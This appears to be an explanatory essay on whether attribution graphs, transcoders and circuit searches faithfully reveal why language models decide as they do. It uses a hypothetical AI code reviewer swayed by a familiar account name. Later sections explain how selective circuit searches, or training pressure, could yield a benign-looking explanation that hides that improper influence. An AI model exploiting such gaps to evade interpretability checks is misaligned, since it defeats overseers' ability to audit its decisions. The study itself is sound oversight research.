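Anthropic has also compared Jacobians in a real model. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, another preliminary update, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, measured the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of transcoders and of the MLP layer they replace, using the 18-layer model from *Circuit Tracing*. The similarity seemed to fall as the transcoders grew, which is awkward because making a transcoder larger is the usual way to shrink its error terms.

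A partial explanation is that each active feature reads along one direction and writes along one direction, so 50 active features can respond to at most 50 independent directions of change, while a real MLP layer responds to many more. One alternative replaces features with linear transformations that switch on and off, each of which can handle many directions at once. It matched the layer's Jacobian substantially better with the same number of active units.

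*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports a similarity of only about 0.3 out of 1 between a transcoder and the original MLP in a late layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B. Nearly all of it came from transcoder features that closely copy a single MLP neuron. The remaining features alone reached about 0.05. The limited number of directions can't fully explain the low similarity, because the MLP's own most active neurons, cut down to the same number as the active features, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher in late layers. Superposition doesn't easily explain it either, since those neurons come from the same layer.

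The features that don't copy neurons were also unstable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. Each transcoder had a million features, but only about 22,000 had a close match in the other, and roughly half of those copied neurons. If two training runs break up the same layer into different features and both reconstruct it well, we can't use good reconstruction to determine which of them, if either, follows the layer's own steps. These comparisons are limited because a Jacobian describes the response to very small changes, and switching a feature off entirely is a large change.

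Nobody knows the right features for Gemma, so it is still unclear how far the learned features are from them. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) avoids this problem by training a small language model on children's stories so that exactly 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer are active at a time. The correct breakdown of a layer's output is therefore known. A transcoder with the same number of features, and the same number active, reached a normalised error of 0.01. But the average cosine similarity between a true neuron's output vector and the closest transcoder vector was only 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees. Part of the gap may come from neurons that are rarely active, which count as much as common ones in this average but contribute little to the error. Still, an error of 1% would look excellent in an attribution graph, and many of the features would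 still be inaccurate.

### A two-step circuit that becomes a single step

A transcoder has to predict each layer's output from that layer's actual input, with a single nonlinear step in between, so any false mechanism has to fit inside one layer. Olah grants that this greatly limits how far a transcoder can diverge from the model's mechanism, but his toy model shows that some divergence is still possible. A CLT allows more, because features in an early layer can write directly to the outputs of later layers.

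*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 study by Georg Lange and colleagues, demonstrates what can happen. They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Each input is either +1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

$$\begin{aligned} e &= \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1) & \qquad f &= \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1) \\ g &= \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1) & \qquad h &= \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1) \end{aligned}$$

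If $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, then $e = 1$ and $f = 0$. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, both are 0. So $e + f$ is 1 exactly when $a$ and $b$ differ, and $g + h$ does the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron, which is on only when both sums are 1:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four detected the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected when one of the two pairs matches.

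In this graph the inputs lead straight to the answer, and $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ play no part. But the network needs both layers. If its second-layer neuron is removed, nothing writes $i$, and cutting the connection between the layers breaks the computation. Ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer, did find both steps, with second-layer features that read only from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. Lange and colleagues call the CLT's failure depth collapse. With every error term at zero, the graph's completeness and replacement scores would both be a perfect 1.

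Skipping a step hides how the network reached its answer, but here the graph still shows the right inputs. The CLT was trained on all 16 input combinations, so its table had to depend on all four inputs. Suppose it had been trained on only the eight combinations in which both pairs differ or both pairs match. Then $e$ or $f$ is on exactly when $i$ is on, and the features that write $e$ and $f$ could also write $i$. Reconstruction would still be perfect on that data, but the graph would trace the answer to $a$ and $b$ and omit $c$ and $d$.

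That variant goes beyond what Lange and colleagues tested, but it is the one that should worry the engineer. If familiar accounts and passing tests nearly always occur together in the CLT's training text, a "tests pass" feature could also contribute the familiar account's share of the approval. The graph would then look benign, with no error node to raise suspicion.

### Why skipping a step costs so little

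The lookup table is no accident of one training run, according to Lange and colleagues. They argue that the sparsity penalty favours it. For each active feature, the penalty depends on the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \dots + 1^2} = \sqrt{N}$$

A single feature that writes to nine layers counts as 3 in the sparsity penalty, while nine separate features, one per layer, would count as 9. If the feature is strongly active, the extra layers add even less to the penalty because the tanh levels off. Some cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) instead keep a fixed number of features active, so they don't penalize additional decoders at all.

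The sparsity penalty does not rule out a huge lookup table, because it counts the features active on each input and ignores how many the dictionary contains. A table with one active entry per input therefore counts as very sparse. The size of the dictionary does limit the table, since shallow networks can approximate deep ones but often need far more neurons. In the toy case, 32 features per layer were plenty for 16 inputs, but twenty yes-or-no inputs have more than a million combinations. Lange and colleagues accept that lookup tables may be infeasible in larger models, which could force a CLT to represent some of the intermediate steps.

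### Signs of depth collapse in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model, so Lange and colleagues could only look for indirect signs. They trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, using the same data and 10,000 features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones. The numbers stayed roughly even in the per-layer transcoders, even though their layers were also trained jointly. This suggests that the CLT's ability to write to later layers caused the imbalance.

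They then built attribution graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma 2 2B, using transcoders that other groups had published. The layers contributed about equally to the top answer with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all the contributions came from the first two layers with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Some of this contrast may come from other differences in training, because different teams trained the two sets of transcoders.

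Both results also have an innocent explanation. Anthropic introduced CLTs partly because models often compute a feature in one layer and then just strengthen it in the next few. A CLT is supposed to represent such a feature once, at the start, which also moves activity towards early layers. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a feature that really persists from layer 0 to layer 10 can look identical to a shortcut past layers 1 to 9.

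In a larger model, any collapse seems to be partial. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained a CLT on Qwen3-8B with 360 active features per token and let training divide them among the 36 layers. An even split would give each layer 10. Layer 3 got 13.8, although it is easy to reconstruct, and the last layer got 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both numbers to early features that write to later layers, as Lange and colleagues' account predicts. But the largest share, 14.4, went to layer 16, in the middle of the model, where reconstruction is hardest. A CLT that had collapsed most of the model's computation into the first layers wouldn't need those features.

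In two open CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature used its connections to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron in the original model, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They read this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But I would expect the same pattern from a genuine feature that several layers compute together, since no single neuron would match that feature either.

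The most concrete case is Gemma 2 2B's completion of the MIT licence, a short software licence it has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the graph from per-layer transcoders, two groups of late features combine to produce the word. One promotes any form of "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. On this account, the model uses its general grammar and adds a small correction for the memorised text. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph has no equivalent of the verb-list features. Most of its connections lead back to features in the first two layers that detect particular tokens or are active almost everywhere, which suggests pure memorisation.

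Lange and colleagues believe the verb-list features are real. The features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Pushing them in the negative direction made the model predict "selling", and this also worked on a licence the researchers had made up, so the features aren't specific to the MIT licence. These results are weaker evidence that the model relies on the features as an intermediate step, because they are in layers 22 and 25 of a model whose last layer is 25. A change so close to the output can alter the next word whether or not the model normally uses those features to choose it.

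One reader of the study objected that the CLT might simply have missed a middle-layer feature in this case. The researchers replied that this was their point, because the loss favors missing such features and so the same failure should be expected again. The argument supports that expectation, but a single licence can't show how often the failure happens. The researchers also concede that the CLT could be right about the licence and that the extra structure could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. The disagreement is already a problem for an engineer, since two standard tools gave incompatible explanations of the same word and neither graph shows which to believe.

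### Whether a wrong route matters if the predictions are right

Another reader cared about unfaithful circuits only insofar as they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for an input on which the toy CLT and the network disagree. It is easy to construct one for a simple version of the lookup table. Take four features, one for each choice of signs in

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\pm(a - b) \pm (c - d) - 3\big)$$

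and add them up. On all 16 original inputs the sum equals $i$. For instance, $a = c = 1$ and $b = d = -1$ gives $2 + 2 - 3 = 1$ from one feature and 0 from the others. Now try $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 0$. In the network, $e = 2$ and the other three neurons are 0, so $i = 2 - 1 = 1$. In the table, the largest value inside any ReLU is $3 + 0 - 3 = 0$, so the answer is 0. The table had matched the network perfectly on everything it was built for, and it fails on the first unusual input.

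Lange and colleagues agree that tests on new inputs would be useful, perhaps in language models too, but they don't think such tests define faithfulness. Two models might multiply numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They would give the same output on every input, but a circuit that described one would still be wrong about the other.

For the code reviewer, the weaker definition covers most of what the engineer wants to know. If the account affects the approval, changing the account changes the decision on some input, and an explanation that omits the account will fail to predict that change. But that input may be hard to find, because nobody can try every code change with every account and every log. People inspect mechanisms partly to learn about the inputs they haven't tried. An explanation that describes the model's own steps gives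 them some reason to expect correct predictions on those inputs, and much more reason than an explanation that only matches tested outputs.

Interventions on the original model reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that even in the experiment where Claude answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", the features the researchers switched on and off came from the transcoder. The test was therefore only partly independent of the tool it checked.

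### Proposed remedies

The remedy Lange and colleagues consider most promising is to have the penalty add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, instead of joining the vectors and taking the length of the result. A feature that writes to nine layers would then count as 9, the same as nine separate features, so skipping steps would no longer reduce the penalty.

They hadn't tried this penalty when they published, but a reader who had trained CLTs on Qwen 3 models with it reported little difference in how active features were spread across layers. The penalty also widened the range of decoder lengths, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set. The tanh may partly explain the weak result, because once it levels off, raising a feature's input from 3 to 9 barely changes the penalty. The experiment was informal and measured only where features were active, so it can't rule out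 an improvement in faithfulness.

Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model with a limit of five layers, a feature in the first layer could no longer write directly to the last, and training would take much less compute because the CLT would need far fewer decoders. Shortcuts within five layers would remain possible, and a feature that truly persists for longer would have to appear several times. Lange and colleagues also considered directly penalising uneven activity across layers, but that could make a CLT learn spurious features for layers that do very little.

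Until a training fix works, they recommend checking suspected shortcuts in the original model by blocking what one layer passes to a later one. If the later layer only strengthens a feature that the earlier one has already computed, the behaviour should persist. If the later layer transforms an intermediate result, the behaviour should break, and a graph that shows a single step is wrong. This test is simple in the toy network because each value has its own direction in the residual stream. Features overlap in a language model, so a researcher first has to find the intermediate result, which the CLT's graph may omit.

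## Decisions spread over many weak parts, and several circuits for one decision

A better transcoder might restore a skipped step or shrink an error node, but it would help less when the model decides by adding up hundreds of small contributions. Every edge in the graph could then be correct, and a reader who saw only the few edges large enough to notice could still misunderstand why the model decided as it did. Such decisions are plausible because a network can compute far more features than it has neurons by using each neuron for many of them.

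### Computing with shared neurons

Superposition, as described so far, is a way to store features. A model also has to compute new features, such as "changes the login code and adds no tests", from stored ones. It can do this with far fewer neurons than one per combination.

Suppose a layer receives 1,000 yes-or-no features $f_i$ and has 10,000 neurons. Each neuron reads a random tenth of the features, the set $S$, and computes

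$$n = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} f_i - 1\Big)$$

so it is on only when at least two of its features are active. For any given pair of features, about 1% of the neurons, or 100, read both. A later layer can take the average of those 100 neurons. If both features are active and nothing else is, each neuron has the value 1 and so does the average. If only one of the pair is active, along with one unrelated feature, about 10 of the 100 neurons also read the unrelated feature and switch on, so the average is about 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 separates the two cases. There are 499,500 possible pairs, and the later layer can check any of them using the same 10,000 neurons.

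This sharing adds noise, because each unrelated feature that is active raises the average by about 0.1. With one feature of the pair and five unrelated features active, the average is about 0.5 and the later layer starts to make mistakes. The method works only if few features are active at once.

There are theoretical limits on how far a network can take this. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit for certain families of tasks with sparse yes-or-no inputs. A network of fixed depth that can compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers. The required width also depends on how later layers read the features. If a single linear map must recover every combination of active features, the width has to grow nearly with the square of the number active. With sparse optimisation, a more elaborate procedure that looks for the few features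 that best account for the activations, the width only has to grow in proportion to that number. For 100 active features, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the linear map needs 10,000 dimensions and sparse optimisation needs 100. These results about what networks could do don't establish how much of a trained language model works this way.

A model that computes this way would be hard to inspect. Each neuron in the example takes 100 features as input and is therefore used for 4,950 pairs of them, so no short label describes it. The later layer averages 100 neurons, so switching off any one of them changes the result by only 0.01.

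### Real connections and accidental ones

Packing many features into few dimensions also creates connections that the model has no use for. If one feature writes to the residual stream along the direction $u$ and another reads along $v$, the connection between them has the strength

$$w = u \cdot v$$

which researchers call a virtual weight. When features outnumber dimensions, many of these products can't be zero, so features affect each other whether or not it helps the model. Interference weights are the connections of this kind that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

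*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, an Anthropic research note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, picks out individual examples in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream 256 numbers wide. The researchers rewrote the model as direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs, which gave about 331 million virtual weights.

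For example, the model correctly completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" favours the output "utions". Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, this weight can only make predictions worse. Someone who treated the largest weights as the model's knowledge would conclude that it had learned a strange spelling rule.

The model has three routes to its output: directly from the current token, through attention and through the MLP. Each gives its highest score to a different wrong continuation ("Mrs", "ely" and "ATION"). The model predicts the correct continuation, "E", because it is the only one that all three routes score fairly highly. An explanation that named only the top contribution from each route would leave out the correct answer.

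To separate useful connections from accidental ones, the researchers measured two quantities. A weight's *effectiveness* is how much it changes the model's predictions:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

Here $a$ lists what the weight adds to each output score on input $x$, and the variance uses the model's output probabilities $p$. A weight that raises every score equally doesn't change the probabilities, and its variance is zero. A weight's *helpfulness* is how much the average training loss rises when the researchers remove it. Helpfulness is the more direct measure, but it takes a lot of computation.

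The size of a weight was an unreliable guide, because helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. It sometimes worked well, as with a feature that responds to Chinese text, whose largest weights pointed sensibly to pieces of Chinese characters. Effectiveness was a better guide. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of the loss), and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. Even so, no gap in the scores separated real connections from accidental ones. For a feature that responds to the endings of French words, some of the most harmful weights ranked among the helpful ones. The 15% of weights left after the heavier pruning still amount to about 50 million connections, about 17 times the number of parameters in the original model.

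These measures average over a huge amount of text, while the engineer is asking about one approval. A connection that hurts the model on average can still have decided this case. It is accidental in the sense that it didn't help the model in training, but it contributes to the margin like any other connection. Averages can also hide a rare connection that matters a lot. Suppose a link from one account name to "approve" changes the model's predictions by one nat, but is active on only one token in a million. Its average effect is 0.000001 nats. If such effects simply add up, somebody could prune 10,000 of these links with a total average effect of 0.01 nats and conclude that they had removed nothing important.

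### Four hundred weak paths

Suppose the code reviewer approves a change when the total support for it is above 2.0. Three visible paths, all starting from good reasons such as passing tests, add 0.5 each, and 400 weak paths add 0.01 each. The total is 1.5 + 4.0 = 5.5, so the model approves.

| What the engineer removes | Total left | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 | approve |
| One visible path | 5.0 | approve |
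| One weak path | 5.49 | approve |
| All three visible paths | 4.0 | approve |
| All 400 weak paths | 1.5 | reject |

Removing parts one at a time shows that each visible path has fifty times the effect of each weak one. This is accurate for single paths, and a diagram of the top three would contain no false edge. But the model would have approved the change without those three, and would have rejected it without the weak paths, which supply 73% of the support. The total would stay above 2.0 until the engineer had removed 350 weak paths, so removing them in groups of ten or even a hundred to test them would not change the decision.

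The example assumes that all 400 paths push the same way. If each had a random sign, they would mostly cancel, and their sum would typically be about $0.01 \times \sqrt{400} = 0.2$. Something has to align them for the sum to reach 4.0. Training could do this if familiar accounts usually submitted good code in the training data, because each training step adjusts every weight that helps, including those that help only a little.

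A common cause would also make the weak paths easier to detect. The influence score in *Circuit Tracing* covers every path, so if the account name fed all 400, it would score as the most influential word in the prompt even though no single path stood out. Weak paths therefore hide the middle of a computation better than its start. They hide both if they run through error nodes, or if many scattered words in the prompt each activate a few of the paths.

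Removing one part at a time can also mislead in a real model, even when only a few parts are involved. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, the task of naming the right one of two people. Removing any one of three selected connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Testing the connections one at a time would therefore have made all three look unimportant.

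### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

The three connections were part of a larger argument by Chen and colleagues that a task has no single circuit to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, had already made that case for networks small enough to check completely. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There is more than one way to build XOR from simpler logical steps:

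$$(a \text{ OR } b) \text{ AND NOT } (a \text{ AND } b) \qquad\text{or}\qquad (a \text{ AND NOT } b) \text{ OR } (b \text{ AND NOT } a)$$

An explanation therefore has to state which parts of the network do the work and which logical step each part performs.

The researchers tested every possible circuit by deleting everything outside it and running what remained. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. They then searched each circuit for interpretations, which assign a logic gate to every neuron so that the neuron's activations always match the gate. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithm's intermediate steps when the researchers swapped the neurons' values between inputs. This stricter test still left 159 perfect matches, spread over both algorithms.

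As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation, and preferring the simplest circuit didn't narrow the choice to one either.

A network this small, trained on a single task, may have unusually large spare capacity. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Language models perform a vast number of tasks, so there is some hope that each task has fewer explanations. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209, because that circuit can continue into each of the later ones.

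### Two circuits that share 4% of their connections

Chen and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small by changing how the search works. An ordinary search rewards a circuit for performing the task, for using few connections, and for leaving the rest of the model unable to do the task. They added a penalty for using any connection in a set $R$, the connections of a circuit they had already found:

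$$L = L_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparsity}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_o L_{\text{overlap}}(R)$$

The search found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each produced the right name every time with the rest of the model set to zero. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either, which is only about twice the 46 or so that two random circuits of these sizes would share. They had 64% of attention heads and MLPs in common, so they differ mostly in how those parts are connected. On eight other tasks, the pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

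Chen and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms are active in the model side by side, but some of their numbers make me doubt that the circuits are so separate. Removing the first circuit leaves 93% of the second in place, yet what remains of the model gets only 46% of answers right. We'd expect an independent second circuit to keep working. Across 20 circuits, averaging about 930 connections each, only 11 connections appeared in every one, but those 11 achieved over 90% accuracy on their own. Counting shared connections hides this common core because it gives every connection equal weight.

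The three connections described earlier came from that core, and by themselves they reached 86.7%. When the researchers banned them, the search couldn't find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy. It succeeded only after they split the task in two by the order of the names in the sentence. So a part that is necessary for the whole task may be avoidable for a narrower set of prompts.

### Why different circuits can give the same answer

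Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why this happens. Let $s_e$ list what connection $e$ adds to the relevant output scores on each test prompt. If contributions simply add up, the effect of a circuit $C$ is

$$S(C) = \sum_{e \in C} s_e$$

and two circuits are interchangeable on those prompts when their sums differ by no more than a small tolerance $\delta$. There are so many possible circuits that some of their sums have to coincide.

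For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose a circuit of 10 parts from 20. If we test these circuits on one prompt, and the sum can take only 1,000 values that differ by more than the tolerance, at least 185 circuits must share a value. With two prompts there are a million possible pairs of values, more than the number of circuits, so no two circuits have to share a pair. Real models have far more possible circuits, but coincidences still become rarer as each circuit has to match more results. They are most common when someone investigates a single approval, because a circuit then has to match only one margin on one prompt.

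An experiment with another search method, Edge Pruning, fits this account. When circuits only had to favour the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4%. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, this overlap rose to 34%.

The final step of the argument uses the margin, $\gamma$, which is the gap between the model's scores for its chosen answer and the nearest rival. If each output score in the circuit differs from the model's by less than $\gamma/2$, the answer stays the same, because a fall in the chosen answer's score and a rise in the rival's together add up to less than $\gamma$. With a margin of 1.0, for example, errors below 0.5 in each score can't change the answer.

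The theorem rests on strong assumptions. It leaves out the model's normalisation steps and treats the effect of each connection as linear close to the model's normal run, although a circuit that keeps 4% of the connections is not close to that run. It also assumes that two circuits with low overlap and matching sums exist. A separate counting argument gives conditions under which they do, but shows only that the two circuits agree with each other. Chen and colleagues assume, and don't derive, that both are close to the full model. The mathematics therefore makes multiple circuits unsurprising, but the evidence that GPT-2 has them comes from the experiments.

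### One mechanism or several

Circuit searches can find different circuits even when the model uses a single mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Chen and colleagues, although Jingcheng Niu worked on both papers. The study used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to predict D. It drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control that sampled tokens by their usual frequency. Three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

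Circuits for rare tokens were larger, and each band had some connections of its own, but those connections also helped when the researchers tested them on other bands. A core that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest. Swapping internal activations between bands gave no sign of different computations. Repeated searches within one band also found different circuits, so Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that a search draws a sample from a set of interchangeable circuits.

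A method that can't detect real differences would also find none, so the researchers trained small models on a task with two distinct rules: copy from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and answer from memory. In the six models where direct ablation confirmed that the rules used different components, their method detected the difference. This makes the negative result more convincing, but the comparison could reliably detect only advantages of at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It also treated each attention head and MLP as a single unit, so it would have missed any specialisation among the features inside them.

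Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured circuits that were not interchangeable, to study what would happen if two competent analysts had to explain the same system to a regulator. Mahale searched GPT-2 small for circuits that perform the naming task, using 15,840 combinations of settings such as the search method, the type of ablation and the score, all taken from published software. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour lies and how concentrated it is.

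Two circuits led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The two most common statements contradicted each other, with 41% of circuits placing the behaviour mainly in early layers and 28% in late ones. The median pair had only 4% of its connections in common. To find out whether the circuits at least behaved alike, Mahale compared which examples each one got right, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

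$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.603 - 0.597}{1 - 0.597} \approx 0.015$$

Two circuits agreed on 60% of examples, almost exactly as often as if each had picked its mistakes at random.

This is weaker evidence against interchangeable circuits than it seems, because many circuits in the pool barely performed the task. A third of them had just ten connections, and at some sizes the accuracy was about 51%. Two circuits with near-chance accuracy will disagree about which examples they get right. Over half the pool was also selected with a score based on how much removing a circuit harms performance, which doesn't require the circuit to work alone. Differences in size distorted the main result too. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the searches were finding something real, even if it wasn't stable.

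But kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, even where circuits were right about 95% of the time, so even accurate circuits tended to fail on different examples. This evidence is harder to dismiss. Both sets of results could be true, because circuits might use the same mechanism on ordinary inputs but fail in different places if each search happened to discard different supporting parts. The studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the input text, while Mahale changed the analyst's settings. Each study supports its conclusion for small models and one or two tasks.

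### Alternatives within a single answer

These experiments look for circuits that cover a whole task. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines individual answers, which is closer to the engineer's problem. It starts from a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which a model answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King* that requires two steps of reasoning, then changed its answer to "Simba" when the researchers removed a group of 18 neurons. Yavuz asked how many neurons must be removed to change an answer in this way, and whether removing different neurons would have the same effect.

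The experiment used three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and up to 11 two-step questions for each. For every question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?"). This reversed the margin to favour the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 combinations of model and question, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 selected neurons. The smallest subset that reversed the margin had one to eight neurons, depending on the combination. In 17 of the 28 combinations, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it.

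Such alternatives were more common when the model's decision was close. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data and calls the finding exploratory, but it makes sense, because many different small changes can reverse a close decision. A minor improper influence could also have changed the outcome in these cases, so a unique explanation would be especially useful, but the engineer is less able to rely on finding one.

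In a multiple-choice quiz about capital cities, Yavuz also found 12 neurons that cut the margin by 27% when set to zero, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other questions changed nothing. Their activations were nearly the same whatever the question, so they apparently supplied a constant signal that the model needed to answer at all. A graph that listed them as reasons for choosing Paris would have been misleading, even though the neurons passed the comparison with random ones.

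### Choosing the benign circuit

For many purposes it's fine to have several valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that, on a pragmatic view, an explanation need only make good predictions or help people control the model. But if one valid circuit for an approval runs through the test results and another through the account name, the engineer will let the change through after seeing the first and investigate after seeing the second.

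This could easily happen with the approval from the first section, where the margin of 1 came from passing tests (+3), a risky edit (−4) and the familiar account (+2). A circuit that contains only the passing tests has a margin of 3 and also answers "approve". It is small, readable and gives the right output because it leaves out both the reason to reject the change and the improper influence that overcame it. It would fail if it also had to reproduce the margin of 1.

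An analyst who wants a benign explanation can keep searching until one turns up. Suppose 10% of the circuits that pass the checks leave out the account. One search then has a 10% chance of returning such a circuit, but 20 independent searches have a chance of $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%, of returning at least one. If the analyst reports only that one, the engineer can repeat every check and find nothing wrong. The overlap penalty would make such a circuit quicker to find. Chen and colleagues put the connections of an earlier circuit in the set $R$, but an analyst could fill it with the connections that carry the account name. Chen and colleagues didn't try to hide a cause in this way, so their results don't show how often it would work. The three connections that the search couldn't do without suggest that it would sometimes fail, but less often for a single approval than for the task as a whole.

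This can happen without anyone being dishonest. A researcher who picks the most readable circuit will tend to favour causes that are easy to label, such as passing tests, over an influence spread across hundreds of weak paths. An automated pipeline that keeps the smallest circuit has much the same bias. Training pressure of the kind described in the first section could also contribute, by favouring versions of the model in which the usual search finds the benign circuit first.

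To guard against selective reporting, Mahale proposes that analysts declare in advance which settings they consider defensible, run all of them, and report what share leads to the same statement. A regulator willing to tolerate 20% disagreement would require a share of at least 80%, and the most common statement in Mahale's experiment reached 41%. This procedure would expose an analyst who ran 20 searches and kept one. But if 90% of the valid circuits left out the account, the statement that the account played no part would still meet the 80% requirement, even for an approval that depended on the account. An engineer who wants to rule out the account should therefore also look for valid circuits that run through it. Even one is a reason to investigate, however many others leave it out.

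## Intervention checks that a wrong circuit can pass

An analyst who explains the code reviewer's approval with a benign circuit will usually defend that explanation with experiments. Switching off the "tests pass" feature in the original model flips the decision to "reject", which suggests that the feature is necessary. Switching off everything outside the circuit leaves the decision at "approve", which suggests that the circuit is sufficient.

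Suppose "tests pass" has the value 1 when the tests pass and −1 when they fail, and the engineer replaces 1 with −1. If the decision flips, the engineer can infer that the model uses this value, but only if the model could have produced −1 in that situation and the rest of the model reacts as it would to a real test failure. The output doesn't show whether these conditions hold, so a wrong circuit can pass the check when one of them doesn't.

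### Effects that the intervention creates

Patching can flip an answer through a route the model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, using an example that needs only two coordinates.

Imagine a part of the code reviewer whose activation is a pair of numbers. The first number is 1 when the tests pass and −1 when they fail, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second number, and a positive value pushes them towards "approve", but on normal inputs it is always 0. So this part has no influence on any decision. Now the engineer patches from a run A, where the tests pass, into a run B, where they fail, along a single direction $v$ of length 1:

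$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + \left(v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B\right) v$$

This replaces how far B's activation points along $v$ with how far A's does, and leaves the rest alone. With $h_A = (1, 0)$, $h_B = (-1, 0)$ and the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the result is

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, and the model approves a change whose tests failed. The patch itself created this effect, but the engineer would conclude that the diagonal direction carries the test result to the decision. Patching along either coordinate alone would not change the decision. Patching the first gives $(1, 0)$, which has the same effect on later layers as $(-1, 0)$, and patching the second leaves the activation unchanged. Makelov and colleagues call the second coordinate dormant and the first disconnected.

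They found such a direction in GPT-2 small, on the task of naming the right one of two people. Some attention heads pass on which name came first, and others use this signal to pick the answer. The MLP in layer 8 sits between them, and earlier work had found that it contributes little. The researchers searched this MLP using distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the output in a chosen way. Patching along that direction, from prompts with the names in the opposite order, cut the model's margin for the right name by 46.7% on average, while patching the whole MLP layer raised it by 8%.

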